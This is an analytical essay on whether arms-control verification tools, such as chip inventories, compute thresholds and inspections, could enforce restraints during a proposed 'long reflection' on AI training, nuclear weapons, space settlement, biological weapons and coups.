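Many arms-control verification tools measure nuclear material, so they have no direct equivalent for AI training. Swabs are the clearest example, because a chip carries no lasting trace of the models it has trained.

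The tools that handle information carry over better. Krawec rates three in detail:

- **A public database of open sources (high feasibility).** The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, refreshes twice a day, and uses AI to rank each item's relevance before analysts check it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission.
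- **Voluntary reporting (medium).** AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their new models, and they could add incidents of misuse or the results of outside audits.
- **A full inventory of hardware (low).** Operators would list every chip, server and cooling system, as nuclear plants list their material.

The ratings are almost the reverse of how much each tool would prove. The inventory is the foundation of nuclear safeguards and is simple to compile, but she rates it low because no authority exists that could demand it. A database of public announcements is easy to build, but a company planning a secret training run would not announce it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan short of switching the chips off needs audited accounts of chip use, because without them a developer could move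 forbidden work to unmonitored chips.

Krawec also wants AI inspectors to check several sources against each other, as the IAEA does, since that habit does not depend on radioactivity.

### The shrinking threshold

AI training becomes more efficient over time, whereas plutonium does not become more explosive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty limiting training to 10^26 operations would have allowed them.

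*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued for three years, developers could get the same result with 1/216 as many operations (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train and assumes a three-month run.

| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same result | H100s needed |
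|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After three years, the chips needed for a run would fit in one room. The reduction is equivalent to the significant quantity of plutonium falling from 8 kg to 37 grams. The world's 2025 stock of chips could supply about 500 such runs at the start of the period and more than 100,000 at the end. By the second year, the runs would also use too few chips to fall under Baker and colleagues' scheme, which covers thousands of chips.

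Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but then inspectors would have to watch more small clusters, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. A better reply is that the sixfold figure comes from a period when companies were racing. Finding better methods takes experiments, many of them on large clusters, so a halt should slow efficiency gains as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes also requiring developers to submit the code for monitored training runs to inspectors, who would look for forbidden new methods. It acknowledges that violators might have small secret data centres, and more efficient methods would make those more useful.

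Kaplan's figure started an argument on the forum LessWrong within a day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that *AI 2040* would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, unmonitored chips become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need, which may be well above what most Claude models used. He guessed that a stronger model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and would still take 10^26 with the latest methods. Even if he is right, progress of sixfold a year would cover a factor of three in about seven months.

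One alternative is to limit what models can do instead of what goes into them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models' abilities with other measures, such as how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

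Such tests would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. But inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the real model, much as they have to tell a real warhead from a dummy. Scher and Thiergart also think the science of testing models is still in its early stages. And by the time there is a finished model to test, it may be too late.

### When the forbidden thing is a file

A trained model is a file of weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a fast internet connection in about 15 minutes. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that if a system detects a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

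The breakout time is therefore the length of the training run. With 32,000 chips, the run takes three months, so monthly inspections might be enough. With 320,000, it takes nine days. A cheat with only 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years, which is a strength of tracking chips, although one year of efficiency gains at the sixfold rate would cut that to about sixteen months. Daley wants records that arrive during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

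Once a model has been trained, inspectors have very little to work with. If a government handed over a forbidden model but kept a second copy, counting material would not reveal it, and there would be no telltale dust like that found in North Korea. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres so tightly that weights cannot leave, and monitoring those buildings closely. That should work against thieves, but when a government owns the building, foreign inspectors would have to control every cable and drive that left it.

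A halt also cannot recall models that developers have already published. It can only limit how much further anyone takes them.

### What the inspectors would learn

The trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is severe here, because one cluster may serve customers, scientists and the army. A rival could learn from reports that look harmless. In Daley's examples, a series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI.

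Daley thinks fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the fear of spying worse. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that no seismologist had derived either number. Each government had decided how much doubt it would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

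Engineers have partial answers. Software could check a log and reveal only whether it shows a violation, much like the zero-knowledge test for warheads. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre would perform such checks, and they think it could protect everybody's secrets. Daley is less sure. He wants the inspected side to be able to confirm what each device collected and kept, but calls it conjecture whether that is possible against a hostile state. He also suggests that rivals test the equipment together before negotiations begin, as seismologists did for two decades before the test-ban treaty, though training costs are falling too fast to allow that much time.

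### The charge that rivals will cheat

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the whole project. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), which the National Institute for Public Policy published, they argue that China favours AI agreements for two reasons. It intends to break the rules while American courts make American companies obey them, and it is behind, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They add that effective verification is almost impossible, because one model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and no inventory changes. (In a note, they say that Claude largely wrote the middle part of the article, which contains this argument.)

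China is behind, and this is a serious obstacle because a government that expects to win a race has little reason to stop it. Daley also accepts this, and says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. The expectation of cheating is a weaker objection. Governments inspect each other because they expect cheating, and the Soviet Union, which Dodge and Hochberg accuse of cheating throughout the Cold War, did destroy its INF missiles in front of American inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg's point about the legal brief concerns how people use a finished model. Scher and Thiergart's scheme checks whether anybody is training a new one, which does depend on the number of chips and the hours they run.

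Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on chips is more troubling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting to suppliers the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed tender documents and found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, so a country can use chips that never enter its territory. An inventory would have to cover the customers of every large cloud company, and it would start with an unknown number of chips already missing.

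But Dodge and Hochberg's proposal relies on controlling chips too. They want the United States to deny China advanced hardware, cloud access and manufacturing tools without any agreement, and smugglers who can evade an international inventory can also evade export controls. Without an agreement, American officials looking for the missing chips would have no right to enter a Chinese data centre and count them.

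## Which restraints of a reflection period could be checked this way

Inspectors could count AI chips, though any inventory would miss some. Other acts that a reflection period would postpone leave inspectors much less to count. For slow changes in how people live and work, it is hard even to say who would be breaking the rule.

### Five questions about a forbidden act

The record of the inspection regimes suggests five questions to ask about any act that a treaty might forbid.

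1. Does it leave a signature? An underground nuclear explosion sends waves into other countries, so seismologists can detect it without anyone's permission.
2. Does it need rare inputs? A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA can build its accounts around them.
3. Does it happen at only a few places? The world has about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants. It has many millions of garages.
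4. Does it take long enough for others to step in? North Korea needed only months to extract the plutonium from fuel rods that had been under IAEA seal.
5. Can anyone bargain with the people who would do it? Iran accepted tight limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but a lone attacker has no oil exports to lose.

Signatures, rare inputs and a small number of sites all help inspectors find a violation, and a regime can manage without one of them if another is strong. For example, seismologists can detect a nuclear test without knowing where a state keeps its plutonium. It is harder for a regime to manage without bargaining. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States raised concerns from at least 2013 that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, and Russia made accusations of its own. NATO (2019) says that Russia continued to develop and deploy the disputed missile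 despite repeated calls to stop. Western governments had about six years to respond to what they considered a violation, but nothing they offered or threatened changed Russia's policy.

The test ban does not give anyone time to step in either. Governments can accept that because one test is rarely decisive, but that reason would not apply to an act that nobody could undo.

The ratings below are inferences from the earlier cases, not findings from any source. The ratings for space and for seizures of power are the least certain, because no inspectorate has experience of preventing either.

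| Act | Signature | Rare inputs | Few places | Time to stop it | Someone to bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making more material for nuclear weapons | Fairly clear | Yes | Yes | Months or years | States |
| Taking nuclear warheads out of storage | Weak | No, they exist already | Yes | Days to months | States |
| Frontier AI training | Weak | Chips, for now | For now | Weeks or months | States and a few companies |
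| Settling space | Clear | Large rockets | Yes | Years before launch, perhaps none after | States and a few companies |
| Engineered pandemic, by a state | Weak | No | Partly | Months or years | States |
| Engineered pandemic, by a small group | None until people fall ill | Perhaps custom-made DNA | No | Unknown, perhaps weeks | Usually nobody |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Late | Mostly no | Partly | Hours or days | Perhaps only the plotters |
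| Slow cultural and economic change | Visible everywhere | No | No | Decades | Everybody |

### Warheads, chips and rockets

A state that wanted far more nuclear weapons than its existing material allows would have to run enrichment or reprocessing plants, which inspectors know how to look for. A state could deploy more weapons faster by using warheads it already has. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the options now that New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side has expired. The United States could load hundreds of nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months because each boat would have to return to port in turn. Putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. Russia has similar options, and if both sides loaded everything they could,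 their arsenals could nearly double.

A limit on deployed warheads alone therefore leaves a breakout time of days. New START also capped launchers that were not in use, to stop either side from expanding quickly, but it did not cap warheads in storage. A reflection period would probably need to limit stored warheads too. Inspectors would then have to check whether an object in a bunker is a real warhead, which is the problem information barriers and zero-knowledge tests are meant to solve.

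Small errors would matter less. The State Department judged from national technical means, with no inspectors in Russia, that Russia may have slightly exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would give Russia very little advantage.

Frontier AI training rates fairly well on the five questions today, but its rating is the most likely to change because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a run needs.

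Settling space looks easier to check, at least at first, since only a few states and companies can build large enough rockets. Satellites that watch for missile attacks would also notice a large launch. But detecting the launch would be too late if the cargo were a probe that could copy itself and travelled too fast to catch. Inspectors would have to see the cargo on the ground, under something like managed access because many payloads are military secrets. They would also have to judge its purpose, since a robot that mines ice for a research station could also mine it for a colony.

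Goldstein and Salib doubt that this restraint is worth having. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that whoever first claims resources in space need not control them for good. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. Owners trade, rivals invent substitutes, and democracies break up companies that grow too strong. They think clear property rights, even on a "seizers keepers" basis, tend to work better than common ownership.

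The history is right, but Rockefeller lived under a government that broke up Standard Oil, and no government would have power over a country that had turned the solar system's resources into weapons. The argument is therefore stronger for companies, or for several countries settling space at once, than for one country with a long lead.

### Germs and coups

Inspectors might expose a biological weapons programme as large as the Soviet one through declarations and repeated visits, but they could miss a small group, which might need only a few flasks.

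Bostrom proposes that a few monitored firms make all synthetic DNA. This would in effect create a rare input, since people could not buy a machine and make it themselves. He also suggests licences to discourage amateur genetic engineering, background checks and monitoring of staff in some kinds of laboratory, and limits on access to some of the newest instruments and information. He describes these measures as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

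These measures would monitor a few firms and a profession, so they are still closer to activity monitoring than to freedom tags. They would work only while the machines stayed rare. If small DNA synthesisers became as common as 3D printers, inspectors could no longer account for them, and the situation would be much like the "easy nukes" scenario.

A seizure of power would be even harder for inspectors to detect. People plan coups mostly by talking, and a coup may be nearly over by the time soldiers surround the parliament. The plotters may also be the government, which decides whether inspectors get visas. Inspectors might have more to check if a ruler intended to replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems, since that would probably take large data centres and factories. But these would look much like data centres that run a hospital system or factories that make delivery robots.

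Goldstein and Salib rely on other safeguards. They discuss a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that advanced AI could make it possible to lock in values for a very long time. The argument assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and Goldstein and Salib point out that no such institution has ever existed. They see regular elections, separation of powers and individual rights as ways to prevent one from forming. Relying on these safeguards makes sense for countries that have them, though a group that seizes power usually attacks them first.

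A reliable lie detector would change this rating more than any camera could. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* mentions lie detection as a technology that might help states coordinate by letting leaders show how determined they were. Inspectors might also use it to ask a few generals and ministers whether they were planning a coup. Today's methods are not accurate enough, and any government that had an accurate one could use it on everybody else.

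### Changes that nobody decides to make

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that the most important irreversible changes come from the small local choices people make every day about work, family, technology and belief, rather than from distinct events. These choices are often correlated, because people copy one another, respond to the same prices and expect the same future. Hanson says they routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would take enormous resources, even where reversal is possible in principle.

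Suppose that most couples in the world decide, each for their own reasons, to have one child instead of two. Each generation will be about half the size of the one before. Nobody will have broken a rule, and no inspector could name the day the decline happened. To prevent it, a government would have to influence millions of private decisions.

Hanson concludes that preventing this kind of change for centuries would take global coordination strong enough to deserve the name "world government", and far more intrusive than what is needed to prevent a few exceptional, localised dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics. He also expects that people would get used to a static world in which everybody debates values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the period might last forever.

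History offers some support for the first part of this argument. Assadi's main example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years most hunter-gatherers died, moved away or became farmers themselves. Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen this if anyone had been able to ask them.

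Assadi sees three things that could in principle stop competition from deciding the future in this way: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or weapons and defences that make territory easy to hold, so that communities can ignore their rivals. Strong coordination does not always need a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves.

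This is a useful counterexample to the idea that only a government can enforce restraint. But the fishers were sharing out one visible activity in one place. Their method would not have shown them whether the town's character was slowly changing, so it does not answer Hanson.

### Growth

Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion from economics. They argue that free markets and democracy systematically produce growth, and that growth brings radical change. At 3 per cent a year, world output would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. If people wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for such change, they would have to hold it off in the meantime, which would mean blocking even modest growth. Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would require banning AI development and space settlement.

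The arithmetic is correct, since output growing at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years. It is also a reason to think that growth will not continue at that rate for very long, with or without a reflection period. Over 10,000 years, the length MacAskill has suggested, output would multiply by about 10^128, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The objection is therefore strongest for reflection periods of a few centuries, when growth could continue and would have enormous effects.

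An EA Forum essay, *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, notes that MacAskill does not clearly say growth must stop, but argues that if people took the long reflection to require this, they would become worse at reflecting. People can get richer together when the economy grows, but without growth they can gain only at somebody else's expense, so they put their effort into politics. They then use moral arguments to win political fights, with the conclusion decided in advance.

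The essay also discusses MacAskill's suggestion that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming too populous, to prevent one culture from conquering the others. Inspectors could check such a limit, because censuses, satellite pictures and food imports would all reveal an extra hundred million people. Foreign inspectors would need to check only the total, but the government would have to keep it down by controlling migration or births, which would mean its own officials supervising families.

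### Forbidding only a few acts

Read more narrowly, the proposal lets people change almost anything and uses treaties to forbid only a few irreversible steps. Ord's version in *The Precipice* is close to this. He would let humanity act before it had finished reflecting, as long as it was confident about the broad shape of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step. Hanson himself allows that people might temporarily slow change in a few limited areas to gain a bit more time for especially important decisions. So his objection does not rule out postponing nuclear build-up, a dangerous kind of AI or the first interstellar probe.

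Under this reading, the acts that inspectors could check are mostly the ones that states would forbid. Some restraints might not need inspectors. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, which suggests that governments sometimes converge without a strict treaty.

On the narrow reading, though, slow change would continue, so the people who finished the debate might want quite different things from those who began it, and competition might have shaped their wishes more than argument had. Goldstein and Salib ask what a reflection period would add if it were part of liberal society, which has already been debating and revising its values for centuries. On the narrow reading, it would add a short list of prohibitions, which is a much smaller ambition than 10 billion people working out the meaning of life together.

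Growth also makes the short list harder to enforce. Suppose a forbidden project costs 1 per cent of world output today. After 200 years of 3 per cent growth, the same project would cost about 0.003 per cent of world output. A treaty that at first covered a few capable states would then have to cover thousands of companies, and perhaps rich individuals. Keeping a few acts checkable might therefore require limits on growth in certain industries, such as chipmaking or rocketry, but not in the whole economy.

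Deciding which restraints belong on the list is a large decision. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection records the objection that nearly eliminating the risk of extinction would take big, irreversible choices about space, global governance and improving human abilities. These are the choices that people were supposed to postpone, and setting up a permanent inspectorate would be one of them.

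### How long treaties have lasted

Ord speaks of centuries, but recent arms-control treaties have not come close to lasting one.

| Treaty | In force from | End, or exit of the main parties | Years | Checks between Washington and Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31 | Inspections for 13 years |
| Open Skies | January 2002 | United States, November 2020; Russia, December 2021 | 19 and 20 | Flights for 18 years |
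| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15 | Inspections for 9 years, data exchange for 12 |

Only New START ended on schedule. The INF Treaty had no end date. Davis records in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Washington had been threatening to leave the Open Skies treaty since at least October 2019, about a year before it did.

If we count the American exit as the end of Open Skies, the three treaties lasted about 22 years on average. A reflection period built from such treaties would need about nine in a row to cover 200 years, and more than 450 to cover 10,000.

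These three treaties are a biased sample because they all failed or ran out. The NPT has been in force since 1970, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. But lasting 56 years is weak evidence that a treaty would last for centuries. A treaty with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting 56 years and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200.

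Treaties can also replace one another. *The Aftermath* notes that a succession of treaties limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 1972 until this February, though no single treaty lasted the full 54 years. Limits can briefly outlive a treaty too. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, quotes Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, saying a few days after the treaty expired, when nobody was inspecting either side, that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

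A few systems of mutual checking have lasted much longer. Assadi mentions a case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work, in which farmers in Switzerland and Japan have avoided overusing common land for centuries without the state's help. These farmers probably had advantages that states lack. Neighbours can see each other's animals and will still be neighbours next year, and nobody can take over the valley by overgrazing for one summer.

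The reflection itself might be shorter than people expect. Goldstein and Salib consider having an AI system do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. They point out that people would then have to choose between obeying its conclusions and debating them like anyone else's. They are unsure whether an AI system that could only argue would persuade many people. If persuasion took generations, the restraint would still have to last that long.

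### Withdrawal, new technology and the breach nobody sees

Any state can leave a treaty, and nobody can force it to promise not to, but other governments can make its departure less dangerous. Restraints on acts such as nuclear tests should survive a withdrawal best, because other states can still detect those acts from abroad. For other restraints, the departing state's breakout time has to be longer than its notice period plus the time others need to respond. Three months' notice offers little protection against bombers that crews can load in days.

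A regime that lasts several centuries also has to survive the many disputes the major powers will have about other things. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. China suspended talks on strategic stability in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. *The Aftermath* argues that arms control can probably no longer be kept separate from the rest of the relationship between two countries, as it largely was in the Cold War.

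New technology also undermines a treaty by making its definitions obsolete. According to Liang, Thomas DiNanno complained in his February speech accusing China of secret nuclear tests that New START had left out tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more. He wanted any successor to cover Russia's novel weapons and address China's growing stockpile. New START limited the weapons that seemed most important in 2010, but by 2026 the United States no longer thought those limits were enough.

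A reflection period would need a standing body that could add new technologies to the list without a fresh treaty each time, much as the Open Skies commission could change the rules on sensors. If this body could add anything by majority vote, it would begin to look like a world government, which is Hanson's worry, but if every member had a veto, it might never add the technology that matters most. As a compromise, it could add items by a large majority for a fixed term, after which they would lapse unless members renewed them. The same rule would make it harder for the whole period to continue forever by default.

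The third danger is a violation that nobody discovers. Suppose some state tries a forbidden act once every ten years and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching each attempt in time. Over 200 years there would be 20 attempts, and the inspectors would have about a 36 per cent chance of catching them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would need a 99.5 per cent chance of catching each attempt. Deterrence, where it worked, would reduce the number of attempts.

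How much a missed violation matters depends on the act. A few hidden warheads would change little, but one self-copying probe on its way to another star might decide who owns a large part of the galaxy. Inspectors can reduce the chance of missing such a probe. Governments could also make a secret launch less decisive, for example by keeping the ability to launch their own probes soon afterwards. That would preserve the balance between them, but it would mean giving up the restraint.

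### Who inspects the strongest

In the missile treaties, the two strongest powers inspected each other. The IAEA has never had as much power over them, because they choose which civilian plants it may inspect and can veto action in the Security Council. So there are good examples of strong states inspecting weaker ones and of equals inspecting each other, but almost none of anyone inspecting a power without an equal.

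Liang reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, refused in February to join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, because Russia and the United States have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut their much larger arsenals first. A weaker state has little reason to accept limits that would make its inferiority permanent. *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump called for three-way talks during a state visit by Xi Jinping in September 2026, and that the Kremlin described Russian–American talks as long overdue.

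A state that was far ahead would have the opposite reason to refuse, since inspection could only slow it down. MacAskill wants to prevent any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and the essay on stagnation suggests that the United States and its close allies might already be nearly that strong. If so, a reflection period that began tomorrow would first have to restrain the country best able to ignore it. The time to agree on inspections is while several powers are still roughly equal, and they would have to stay roughly equal for as long as the inspections continued.

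Beyond that, the only people well placed to check the strongest state are its own citizens. Engineers can report a secret project, newspapers can print the report, courts can order officials to hand over documents, and voters can remove a government. Goldstein and Salib defend liberal institutions as an alternative to a specially designed reflection period, but those institutions would also help inspectors during one. A closed state would have to admit more foreign inspectors to give its rivals the same confidence, and it would probably have more to hide from them.
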